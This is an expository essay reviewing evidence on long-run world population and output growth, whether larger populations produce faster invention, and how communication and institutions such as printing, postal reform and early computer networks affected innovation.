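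Around 1693, population switched to a much faster curve, with a C of 263 billion person-years, that reaches infinity in 2030. For the roughly 580 million people alive at the switch, the old equation gives a growth rate of 0.09% a year and the new one gives 0.39%. The growth rate therefore roughly quadrupled without a matching change in the number of people. On the old curve, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today.

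The change can't have been so abrupt, since 1693 is only the date at which two fitted curves cross. De Long's figures show a slower rise that began in the sixteenth century. In both series, though, growth per person-year fell for thousands of years, rose in the early modern period and was then fairly steady until the late twentieth century.

Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, but most of the population growth in the 1700s was in China, which had not yet industrialised. In Kremer's regional figures, the world gained 290 million people between 1700 and 1800, of whom 170 million were in China and 60 million in Europe. China's population more than doubled. Coal may explain why growth stayed high later, but most of the early rise must have had some other cause.

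For the period since 2000, Yakovenko modifies the hyperbola so that it no longer rises to infinity, and predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations figure that DeGeurin cites for 2026 is already slightly higher, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank data, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

### A sequence of exponentials

Hanson proposed that history consists of a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He fitted a sum of four exponential curves to world output since two million BC.

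| Mode of growth | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

In this account, a new way of producing things starts as a tiny part of the economy. It grows faster than the rest but has little effect on the total for a long time. Eventually it becomes the largest part and determines how fast the whole economy grows. Farming, for example, spread for several thousand years before the point at which it overtakes hunting in Hanson's model.

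The sum of exponentials missed the data by an average of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which had reached infinity by 2004. The comparison isn't quite fair, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers (a starting size and a growth rate for each), while a hyperbola has two or three. A curve with eight can follow bends that are only errors in the estimates. Hanson also found it hard to say what the unnamed mode was. It seemed to be there mainly because the model couldn't fit the gradual change from farming to industry without it.

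He preferred another version in which growth modes can complement or replace each other. It needs only three modes, hunting, farming and industry, and its average error is 1.7%. Industry and farming complement each other, so the transition between them takes centuries. Industry's own doubling time is only 6.3 years, and its contribution was due to overtake farming's in 2020. Those numbers imply that world output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year by then. It has grown at about half that rate, so this model, like the hyperbola, predicted an acceleration that didn't happen.

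Modes and a hyperbola also differ less than they seem to, because enough exponential parts can add up to a hyperbola, as the example of the two groups growing at different rates showed. Hanson is really claiming that very few changes mattered, perhaps three in two million years, and that everything else was either minor or followed from them.

Population could still play a role. Hanson suggests that the faster modes may not have started earlier because each needed an economy above a certain size. Alternatively, the number of chances to discover a new mode may be proportional to the size of the economy. In either case, a larger population would make the next mode start sooner, even though growth within a mode didn't depend on the number of people.

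### One industrial jump, or a noisy acceleration

Garfinkel's alternative involves only one change of pace, around the Industrial Revolution. He considers the earlier figures too poor to show whether growth was already accelerating. On this view, the earlier growth rate gave no sign of the coming change.

The figures since 1000 BC give this some support. Population growth showed no clear trend at first, going from 0.12% a year to 0.044% and then 0.094%, before it rose to 0.21% after 1500 and 0.5% after 1750. Kremer tested for a break at 1800 and found none in the full record, but he did find one when he left out the years after 1960, when growth was levelling off. He thought people might have become better at research around 1800, or that one discovery had led to a group of related ones.

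The increase was gradual, which counts against Garfinkel's view. In the table, population growth and output growth both rose in every period from 1500 to 2000. A change that takes several centuries could be either a single transition between two steady rates or continuous acceleration. Even by Hanson's figures, population grew about a hundred times as fast after 10,000 BC as before it, so the rate must also have changed at least once before 1500.

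Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing too strict a version of the theory. Growth is faster than exponential whenever B, the exponent in Roodman's formula, is above 0, so evidence that B isn't exactly 1 counts only against a strict hyperbola. His estimate of 0.55 means that each doubling of output raises its growth rate by 46%, compared with 100% if B were 1.

The table's first and last rows allow a crude estimate of B. Between them, population's growth rate rose 65-fold while average population rose about 380-fold, which gives a B of 0.7. The output figures give about 0.6. Both values are well above 0 and below 1, so growth accelerated but growth per person-year fell over the whole period.

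However, a single jump would also give a B above 0 when fitted to the whole record. To rule out a single jump, we need to see acceleration in the figures from before it, and the amount of acceleration there depends on which periods are compared. From the first row to the first millennium AD, population's growth rate rose only 1.6-fold while population rose 19-fold, so B is 0.16. Ending the comparison in 1500–1750 raises B to 0.5. Between the first millennium and 1500–1750, B is about 1.6. A single constant B would be very unlikely to produce all three values.

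Roodman's model treats output as growing by the formula plus random shocks, good or bad. Shocks have lasting effects because a larger economy grows faster. In a strict hyperbola with C at 200 billion person-years, for instance, a population of 200 million would reach infinity in 1,000 years. If luck made it 10% larger, it would do so in 909 years. The same 10% at 2 billion people would bring the date forward by only nine years. Small accidents in ancient times could therefore shift the modern take-off by a century, and a plague or a golden age doesn't refute the underlying law.

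When the model was fitted to output since 10,000 BC, its median date for output becoming infinite was 2047. Infinite output is impossible, but the result shows how strongly the long record, taken at face value, points to further acceleration.

A single accelerating process can fit a much more irregular history if it is subject to random shocks. But this also makes the theory harder to test, because a slow millennium or a sudden industrial take-off can be attributed to chance. Shocks that are independent from year to year should mostly cancel out over a century, so growth that stays above or below what the formula predicts for several centuries suggests that something in the formula has changed. The first millennium AD is one such period, and the two centuries after 1750 may be another.

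## Do larger populations invent faster?

Population and technology can each raise the other. A fairer test than the world curve would therefore compare populations that differed in size for reasons unrelated to technology and couldn't copy each other's inventions. Rising seas after the last ice age created a few such cases.

### Five regions that lost contact

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between regions. For thousands of years afterward, the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island had almost no contact with one another. Kremer treats this isolation as a natural experiment. If all five regions started with similar technology and equally dense populations, the larger ones had more potential inventors. By 1500 they should have had better technology and therefore more people per square kilometre.

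| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 or 0.007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

The last column comes from the simple model, in which λ and φ are both 1. Kremer set the productivity of research so that the model matches the Old World's population density. He gives two different areas for Flinders Island, but it is the smallest region either way.

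Regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did too, but they lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

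This comparison avoids two problems with the world curve. The sea determined how much land each region had, so better technology can't explain why some regions started with more people. Collins also notes that Kremer's million-year series begins with ancestors whose brains were smaller than ours, so some of the acceleration might come from rising intelligence rather than population growth. By 10,000 BC, everyone in the five regions was a modern human.

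Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have only a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the larger regions had other advantages. The Old World had more plants and animals suitable for domestication, which Ashraf and Galor linked to earlier farming and, much later, to better technology. More than half of Australia is desert, and Kremer suspects that it was already thinly populated when it lost contact. Any advantage that comes with more land could produce the same ranking, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of such advantages from the effect of population.

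The model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the sizes of the differences between them. The Americas had more than six times the density it predicts. If Kremer assumes a larger world population in 10,000 BC and counts sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the prediction rises to about 0.2 people per square kilometre, still little more than half the estimated density. To match the Old World's density, the model also needs annual population growth of 3.35% for each billion people, over six times the figure from Kremer's regression on world population.

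Kremer adds that Britain fell behind after the sea separated it from Europe around 5500 BC, and that immigrants later brought farming and metalworking. But farming spread to Britain from far away, so it would probably have arrived late even if the land bridge had remained.

### How a small population might lose skills

In Kremer's simple model, a tiny population progresses very slowly but never loses technology. Yet Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their ancestors' technology. At Rocky Cape, in north-west Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 500 years later.

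Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained such losses with a model of learning. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. The more learners there are, the better the best copy is likely to be, and the next generation learns from whoever made it. The average change in skill per generation is:

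change in skill = S × (ln N + 0.58) − L

N is the number of people who learn from one another, L is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and S is how widely copies vary. Skill improves if the first term is larger than L and declines if it is smaller.

Suppose L is seven times S for one skill and eight times S for a harder one. A group needs about 600 learners to maintain the first skill and about 1,700 to maintain the second. If the sea reduces a group of 4,000 learners to 1,000, they will keep improving at the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one. Henrich thinks something like this happened in Tasmania. He says Tasmanians ended up with about 24 kinds of tools, while mainland Australians had nearly all of those and hundreds more.

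In *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) dispute these figures. They count 11 Tasmanian tools, compared with 10 to 16 in the three other Aboriginal groups with comparable data. The Tasmanian toolkit was the simplest of the four, with 14 parts, but the toolkit of the Tiwi, who live on islands off northern Australia, had only 16. The two sides may be counting different things, since Henrich's list of mainland tools includes string bags and drinking bowls as well as hunting gear.

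Collard and colleagues' more serious objection is that Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, whereas Henrich's model implies that the hardest skills should go first. Bone points are the only tools that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and they can be made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. Collard and colleagues suggest that people may simply have stopped needing bone points, perhaps because they had used them to make clothing. Henrich also connects the bone tools with warm clothing, but he regards the loss of both as harmful in a cool climate.

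The evidence about fishing is no clearer. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Henrich cites reports that Tasmanians refused fish when Europeans offered it. But the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people had caught. Henrich replies that seal bones still appear after the fish bones stop. Even if Tasmanians gave up fishing, they may have had better sources of food. The first farmers in Britain also ate no seafood, although their population was growing quickly.

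In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small societies suggest that people learn mostly from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, or always copied the most common method, population size would make no difference. A smaller group could compensate by practising more.

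Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a tenth of the time, skills change at a tenth of the speed, but the population needed to maintain them stays the same. They also argue that people usually learn from their parents first and from experts later. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people report learning most skills from their parents, but young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters.

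This reply defends the model well but doesn't support the Tasmanian example, which Henrich and colleagues left for a separate paper. Their example from Tonga is better evidence that people can lose a valued skill. A weaving technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition disappeared there after Europeans arrived, and weavers later began to reconstruct it from an old piece in a museum. However, European contact changed much more in Tonga than the number of weavers.

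### Fishing tools on Pacific islands

Pacific islands provide more cases than Kremer's regions, and the sea limited contact between the islands. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time Europeans first reached them, counting the kinds of tools and the working parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever has sixteen.

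Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across the ten societies studied, doubling the population went with about 20% more kinds of tools. Larger populations also had more complicated tools. Both relationships held after allowing for how thoroughly anthropologists had studied each society and for the risk that its food supply would fail. Contact with other societies seemed to matter too, since four of the five societies with frequent contact had more kinds of tools than expected for their population.

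But better fishing tools also feed more people. Under the cube rule, supporting twice as many people on the same land takes 26% better technology. That is close to the 20% increase in tools, so a similar pattern could appear even if technology determined population and extra people invented nothing. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because the islands differ greatly in size and a count of fishing tools is only a rough measure of technology.

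Vaesen and colleagues suggest that specialisation could explain the pattern. Larger societies have more specialists, who can master harder crafts because they practise only one. If so, Henrich's explanation would be wrong, but a larger population would still have led to better technology.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar pattern in 40 farming and herding societies. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts, and the risk of food shortages didn't explain the relationship. Collard, who also worked on this study, is now a leading critic of the population explanation.

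### Hunter-gatherers and the risk of going hungry

The results for hunter-gatherers are different. Collard and colleagues reviewed eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. The Pacific study and the one on farmers and herders supported population size, but none of the six on hunter-gatherers did.

| Evidence | What predicted technology |
|---|---|
| 20 groups worldwide | Risk of food shortage |
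| Much the same groups, with further measures | Risk of food shortage and how often people moved |
| 85 groups in western North America | Environmental risk |
| 49 groups worldwide | Risk of food shortage |
| Spear and arrow points in Texas over more than 12,000 years | Global temperature |
| A change from nets to hooks in California | Changes in the costs and benefits of fishing |

Environmental risk could lead people to make more specialised tools. Where a failed hunt might mean starvation, people have good reason to make a different tool for each kind of prey, whereas a few general tools are enough where food is plentiful all year. Among the 49 groups, larger populations had more complex tools in some comparisons, but the relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for risk and mobility.

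*Expanding the causal menu* (2024) also finds growing support for risk as a cause of complex technology among hunter-gatherers. On current evidence, the environment predicts their toolkits better than population does.

Henrich and colleagues reply that the studies measured the wrong population. Their theory depends on how many people share knowledge, which could be far more than the number in a local group. One study treated nine Shoshone groups as separate, although their members married and held rituals across groups. If neighbours share their tools, a group of 300 may have as many kinds of tools as a group of 3,000, just as we wouldn't expect a small American town to have fewer kinds than a big city.

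The population figures were also poor. Henrich and colleagues checked the figures for 15 Californian groups against another source, and only one matched. For one Yokuts group, the studies' source gave 360 people and the other gave 3,900. Errors this large could hide a real effect. Several of the six studies also used overlapping data, so the six results are not independent.

Collard and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. Hunter-gatherers tend to have simpler tools in places with more food, even though those places usually support denser populations. The population explanation could hold only if better population figures showed that populations were larger where food was scarcer.

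That answer isn't decisive, because risk could affect tools strongly even if population also had a weaker effect. The studies tried to separate the two effects, but large errors in the population estimates would make population's effect look smaller. Henrich and colleagues give good reasons why the studies could have missed an effect of population, but they don't show that there was one.

### Experiments with groups of students

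In an experiment, researchers set the size of each group, so technology can't have determined it. Maxime Derex and colleagues did this in 2013 with 366 male students, who played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, reports that the players learned to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net, then tried to copy or improve the designs over 15 rounds. The net was harder to make but brought a larger reward.

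In a game described in Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, larger groups of players developed more effective designs. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make a net and fall back on making an arrowhead. Players could choose whom to copy, so the result didn't depend on Henrich's assumption that everyone copies the best person.

*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. Comparing groups of different sizes is tricky because a group of 16 makes eight times as many attempts as a pair, so its best design would probably be better even if nobody learned from anyone else.

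Results from other experiments also conflict. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people work on jigsaw puzzles in successive generations. Each person saw either one or three partly finished puzzles from the generation before. The number of correctly placed pieces increased over the generations only when people saw three.

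*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result for paper planes. Planes flew further over the generations when each person learned from one earlier maker, but not when they learned from two or four. People who learned from more makers saw better planes, but may have had too much to remember and failed to copy the best features. Those who learned from one maker improved about as much as people who worked alone.

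These experiments show that a larger group can help people keep and improve a skill, but only if they can use what the others know. They provide little evidence about how invention changes when a population grows from a million to a billion, because even the largest groups had only 16 people and most designs came from examples the researchers provided.

### Does doubling the population double invention?

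Doubling the population doubles the rate of invention if λ, the returns to research input, is 1. Kremer's comparison of regions is the best evidence in this section on the speed of progress, because the regions started from roughly the same point and had the same amount of time to develop.

If every region began with the density Kremer assumes, population grew by an average of 0.044% a year in the Old World and 0.021% in the Americas, or 2.1 times as fast in the Old World. If λ and φ were both 1, it should have grown about eight times as fast there, because the Old World's lead widened from 2.2 times as many people to 29 times. Comparing the growth rates only with land area, of which the Old World had 2.2 times as much, would suggest that λ is about 1, but that comparison ignores the widening lead.

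Different combinations of λ and φ could explain the smaller difference. If land's share of output is one-third, a λ of 0.9 and a φ of −1.8 would produce the two densities. People would then contribute to progress almost in proportion to their numbers, but proportional progress would get much harder as technology improved. These values are close to Jones's rough estimate for the modern American economy. A λ of 0.1 and a φ of 3.7 would fit equally well. More people would then make very little difference to the speed of progress, which would rise mainly because of existing technology. The economist David Romer pointed out to Kremer that a λ below 1 and a φ above 1 could explain the Americas, but Kremer had already ruled out such a high φ.

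Kremer estimated λ from world population, whose growth rate varied with population raised to a power between 0.9 and 1.4. With φ no higher than 1, this implies a λ of about 1 or more. The isolated regions don't easily fit that conclusion, because if the power is 1, their densities point to the second pair of values, with a λ of only 0.1. Differences in land quality or initial population could explain the conflict, so the regions can't determine λ.

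In Henrich's model, population growth speeds up improvement much more in a small, isolated population than in a large one. For the skill that needs about 600 learners, doubling their number from 1,000 to 2,000 makes the skill improve 2.4 times as fast, but doubling it from 1 million to 2 million makes it improve only 9% faster. If skill measured technology directly, λ would be about 1.3 in the first case and 0.13 in the second.

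*Greater than the sum of its parts?* reaches a very different result by assuming that each person has some chance of inventing a tool and that larger populations are less likely to lose one. Twice as many people then invent twice as many tools a year, and each tool lasts twice as long, so the population eventually has four times as many tools. If people also combine existing tools to make new ones, the number can rise sixteenfold. In the Pacific, populations twice as large had only about 20% more kinds of tools. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) shows that population also has a much weaker effect if researchers define complexity to mean that a tool's parts depend on one another.

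Most of the evidence from islands and hunter-gatherers concerns how much technology a population had, not how quickly people invented it. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) explains that a large toolkit could come from faster invention, slower loss or both. One of the few studies to separate invention from loss looked at words instead of tools. Henrich and colleagues report that larger Polynesian populations gained new words faster, while smaller ones lost words faster.

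If population only limits how much technology people can keep, progress may not accelerate. Suppose doubling the population raises that limit by 20%. Under the cube rule, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, but they could keep only about 1.7 times as much technology, so progress would slow and eventually stop. Growth could sustain itself only if each doubling of population raised the limit by at least 26%. A sample of ten islands is too small to distinguish 20% from 26%.

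## How much of the acceleration do communication and institutions explain?

Population growth per person-year rose by a factor of about 2.5 between the first millennium AD and 1750–1850. A larger population alone can't explain this increase. People may have become better at learning from one another, or inventors may have had more to gain from their work. Over longer periods, how much population size leaves unexplained depends heavily on how researchers think it affects invention.

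### Population, earlier discoveries and rewards

In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones simulated the world economy from 25,000 BC onward, using the general equation for invention. Research input, the number of people who work on new ideas, depends on population size and on how much society pays inventors through patents, prizes or patronage. Workers in the simulation can choose between inventing and producing goods, so if inventors receive 1% of output, 1% of workers become inventors.

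The table shows how many more new ideas people produced each year than in 25,000–10,000 BC. An "idea" here is a unit of technology rather than a particular invention. Apart from rounding, the last column is the product of the other three.

| Period | Rewards to inventors | Population | Earlier discoveries | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
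| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 26.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 39 |
| 1–1000 | 6.9 | 19.1 | 2.0 | 267 |
| 1000–1500 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 2.3 | 1,027 |
| 1500–1900 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 1900–2000 | 244.7 | 107.8 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

Jones attributes a factor of 108 in the twentieth century to the larger population, a factor of 4 to earlier discoveries, and a factor of 245 to better rewards for inventors. Before 1900, population and rewards mattered about equally. If rewards had stayed at their nineteenth-century level, the simulated industrial revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

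These factors follow from the values of λ and φ. The workforce was about 500 times as large in 1900 as in 25,000 BC, but Jones sets λ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated research, which reduces the workforce's contribution to 500^0.75, or a little over 100. Technology was 17.5 times as high, and with φ at 0.5 it contributes the square root of that, about 4. For rewards, Jones assumes that inventors received 5% of output in the twentieth century and calculates that they received 0.003% in 25,000–10,000 BC.

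Jones inferred the 0.003% rather than measuring it, choosing the share paid to inventors in each period so that the simulated population matched Kremer's estimates. The factor of 245 is therefore whatever population and earlier discoveries couldn't explain. The equation has no terms for communication, education or scientific method, so if printing had made every inventor twice as productive, the calculation would have shown this as higher pay for inventors.

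The results for some periods are hard to believe. When population grew too slowly to fit the model, Jones set rewards to zero and assumed a temporary fall in productivity, as might happen in a war or famine. As a result, nobody in the simulation discovers anything from 500 BC to AD 600, 1100 to 1500, or 1600 to 1700, although those periods include the work of Archimedes, the invention of the printing press and Newton's laws of motion.

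The residual also depends on λ and φ. With the same total and the same rise in technology, a λ of 1 would raise population's factor to about 500 and reduce the residual to about 50. If φ were also 1, as in Kremer's simplest model, the residual would be about 12.

Although earlier discoveries raised the output of new ideas by a factor of 4, they reduced technology's proportional growth rate by the same factor, because Jones assumes a φ below 1. Technology was already 17.5 times as high, so producing 110,000 times as many ideas made it grow only about 6,300 times as fast.

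The factors also multiply one another, so the benefit of better institutions depends on population. Doubling the share of people who invent adds 1,000 inventors to a society that started with 1,000 and a million to a world that started with a million. Jones suggests that this is why better property rights could raise living standards so quickly in modern times.

### What people gain from contact

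People in isolated places often have to invent the same things. Suppose ten valleys have 100,000 people each, who improve their valley's technology by 0.01% a year. If the valleys come into contact, people in each can also use discoveries from the other nine. Technology then improves by 0.1% a year everywhere, provided people stop duplicating one another's work. Growth per person-year rises tenfold, even though nobody has more ideas than before.

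Contact also lets people combine inventions from different places. If two isolated valleys have ten inventions each, with none in common, people in each can try 45 pairs, or 90 in total. After contact they can try 190, because they can also pair each invention from one valley with each from the other. Most pairs will be useless, but some of the useful ones may be pairs that neither valley could have tried alone.

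A larger network also lets people specialise more narrowly. A craftsman needs enough customers to make a living from lenses alone, and a researcher who studies only lenses needs colleagues who can handle the rest of a problem.

Finally, people in contact are less likely to lose what they know. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, compares a story that loses details each time neighbours retell it with an email that they forward unchanged. The content of the message also matters. In an experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, players who could see the full recipe for an item reproduced it easily, while those who saw only part of it had to work out the missing combinations.

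Von Foerster's group thought that a larger coalition would deal better with hazards and improve its members' living conditions. They therefore expected the growth rate to depend weakly on population, but in the curve they fitted, it was almost exactly proportional to population.

That fit isn't evidence for the role of communication. The formula counts everyone alive, even peoples like the Romans and the Maya who could hardly have been in the same coalition, and it contains no measure of how well people communicate. If communication makes a coalition more effective, growth per person-year should have risen as printing and postal services spread, but the formula keeps it almost constant. Kremer's population estimates fit the communication argument better between 1000 and 1850, when growth per person-year rose. It stopped rising as the telegraph and telephone arrived, although by then population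 was no longer a good measure of technology.

### Possible links and useful ones

Counting the possible links between people suggests that communication should have an enormous effect. Each of N people can link with N−1 others, and each link joins two people, so there are N(N−1)/2 possible links. Ten people have 45 possible links, and twenty have 190. Doubling a large population roughly quadruples the number.

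If each possible link between two people produced ideas at a steady rate, λ would be 2, and each person would become more inventive as the population grew. Between AD 1 and 2023, the population rose 47-fold and the number of possible links rose about 2,200-fold. But people have time for only a small fraction of their possible links. The table uses an assumed limit of 100 contacts per person.

| People | Possible links | Links in use | Share in use |
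|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 50,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 50 million | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 500 million billion | 50 billion | 0.00001% |

The number of possible links between people grows with the square of population, but the number in use grows only in proportion to population. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the average person in England and Wales posted about 17 letters in 1849, so even cheap postage can't have given most people many regular correspondents.

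Many links also bring people information they already have. In a model in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the best performance of a fully connected group rises only with the logarithm of its size. Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 members therefore raises the best performance no more than growing from 100 to 1,000, although it adds about a hundred times as many links. In a group of fixed size, members discover fewer different items as links are added.

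Better equipment doesn't remove these limits. Heylighen estimates that a courier carrying a letter on horseback transmitted an average of 0.03 bits per second, compared with billions for a fibre-optic cable. People can't read or test ideas billions of times faster than they used to, so the gain is much smaller than the increase in transmission speed suggests.

### What printing did for cities

Historical changes in the cost of communication give better evidence than counting links. The first printing press started work in Mainz between 1446 and 1450. By 1500, 205 European cities had presses and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared the growth between 1500 and 1600 of 495 cities, 135 of which had early presses.

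The cities with presses had grown no faster than similar cities in the previous century. But by 1600 they were about 21% larger than they would otherwise have been, after allowing for differences such as initial size, ports and universities. For 202 cities with more complete records, the estimate is about 40%.

Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. To check this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. The alloy for casting type was a trade secret that printers trained in Mainz gradually took to other cities, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early. Distance from Mainz had not predicted growth before printing. This method puts the effect of an early press on city growth at about 79%, but the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a city more than three times as large.

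Nearly all of the benefit from printing presses went to port cities. In cities without ports, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Presses produced hundreds of handbooks that taught merchants arithmetic, bookkeeping and currency conversion, skills that were especially useful in long-distance trade.

The study measures the growth of cities rather than invention, and cities grew mostly through migration. Printing probably did less for industrial technology, because craft skills spread mainly when skilled workers moved. Printers kept their own method for casting type out of print until 1540. Dittmar notes that economists have found no effect of printing on the productivity or income of whole economies.

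The same comparison provides a limited test of institutions. Cities in regions with more secure property rights grew faster between 1500 and 1600, as Jones's explanation would suggest, but they did not grow faster over the whole period from 1500 to 1800.

### Cheap letters and early email

Britain's postal reform of 1840 provides a more direct test of the effect on invention. Postage had depended on distance and the number of sheets, but the reform introduced a flat rate of a penny for a standard letter. The cost of sending three sheets from London to Edinburgh fell from 39½ pence to 2 pence. The number of letters rose from 73 million to 151 million within a year and reached 312 million by 1850.

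Hanlon and colleagues traced the scientists who wrote for the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* between 1830 and 1849, and those they cited. Before the postal reform, authors cited fewer scientists in places that were expensive to write to. About 70% of this effect disappeared afterward. The study compared pairs of places whose postage fell by different amounts, so a general increase in citations can't explain the result.

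To estimate the effect on patents, the researchers calculated how much easier the reform made it for each town to write to other important towns. An improvement of one standard deviation, a typical difference between towns, brought 2.2% to 3.3% more patents. That estimate is marginally significant and excludes London, which produced far more patents than anywhere else. It also compares towns with one another, so it doesn't measure how much the reform raised invention in the whole country.

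*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) studied Bitnet, an early computer network that gave American universities email and file transfer. It tracked publications from 270 universities in seven electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. Connecting to Bitnet raised collaboration between institutions by about 40% on average. The total number of papers in the journals didn't grow, so this shows a change in how people did research rather than an increase in research.

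Middle-ranking universities gained most, mainly by working with top universities nearby. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide up the work. One university could run an experiment on expensive equipment and send the data to another for analysis. The benefit was greatest for universities near each other, probably because email works best when people also meet in person.

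Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that a connection to Bitnet also led to about 0.3 more university patents a year per 100,000 people living nearby. Most of the increase came from inventors who hadn't worked together before, and all of it came from patents closely related to science. Corporate inventors, who had no access to Bitnet, didn't patent more. However, the average university patent received fewer citations after the connection, so counting patents probably overstates the gain.

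These studies show that cheaper communication can increase exchange. It may also increase invention, though the evidence for that is weaker. The studies compare places that gained more with places that gained less, over periods of ten to a hundred years. None can show what share of the world's acceleration came from communication.

### When less contact works better

More contact doesn't always lead to more discoveries. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had students search for a cure for an imaginary virus by mixing ingredients. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students worked in groups of six. The students could follow two separate series of discoveries, and the best cures required combining results from both.

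*The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) describes an experiment in which groups of students searched for cures. In some groups, everyone could see everyone else's results. In others, students worked in pairs and occasionally changed partners. None of the students in the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, compared with 58% of those in the partly connected groups. When everyone sees the same early success, they tend to follow the same path, and nobody makes the other discovery that has to be combined with the first.

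The result depends partly on the task, which the researchers designed so that a group had to explore two paths. A problem with only one path would reward people for copying the best solution immediately. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, used a model to argue that knowledge accumulates fastest when a population is neither fully connected nor too fragmented. But *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* found that the best type of network under some conditions can be the worst under others.

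Some real societies have a similar structure. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans* describes a study of the BaYaka, foragers in central Africa, who used 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knew all of them. People in different camps know different parts of this knowledge and share it only occasionally. Connecting such camps more closely might help people learn existing remedies but make them less likely to discover different ones.

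### Separate cause or part of the feedback?

Writing, printing and computer networks are technologies, so when they help people invent, earlier technology is speeding up later technology, as in the feedback reading. In the example of the ten valleys, the number of people and the number of ideas each person has stay the same. If a new kind of boat connected the valleys, technology caused the acceleration, even though it did so by enlarging the connected population.

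So if the population explanation includes better communication, it also includes some feedback from technology to its own growth. As technology connected more people, growth per person-year would rise, even if growth per *connected* person-year stayed constant.

This feedback may still be too weak to make technology accelerate by itself. Suppose λ is 1, φ is 0.5 without any improvement in communication, and population is constant. Each doubling of technology then reduces its growth rate by 29%. To prevent this, each doubling would have to improve communication enough to raise effective research input by 41%. A larger increase would produce superexponential growth without more people.

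Better communication can enlarge the connected population only until it includes everyone. It could account for the factor of 2.5 since the first millennium if the share of the world's people with whom the typical inventor had useful contact rose from 40% to 100%, or from 10% to 25%. Such changes are plausible, but there is no direct evidence that they happened. Any large gain must have come from better communication within the Old World, where about 97% of people already lived in 1500, by Kremer's figures. Contact with the Americas added only about 3% to the Old World's population.

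Some improvements in communication had a separate cause. The penny post changed law and pricing but used roads, coaches and railways that already existed. London had had its own penny post since 1680, and the government had raised long-distance rates partly to pay for the Napoleonic Wars. A government can also introduce patents or prizes without any new technology. These changes count as institutional, although richer and more populous societies may find them easier to afford.

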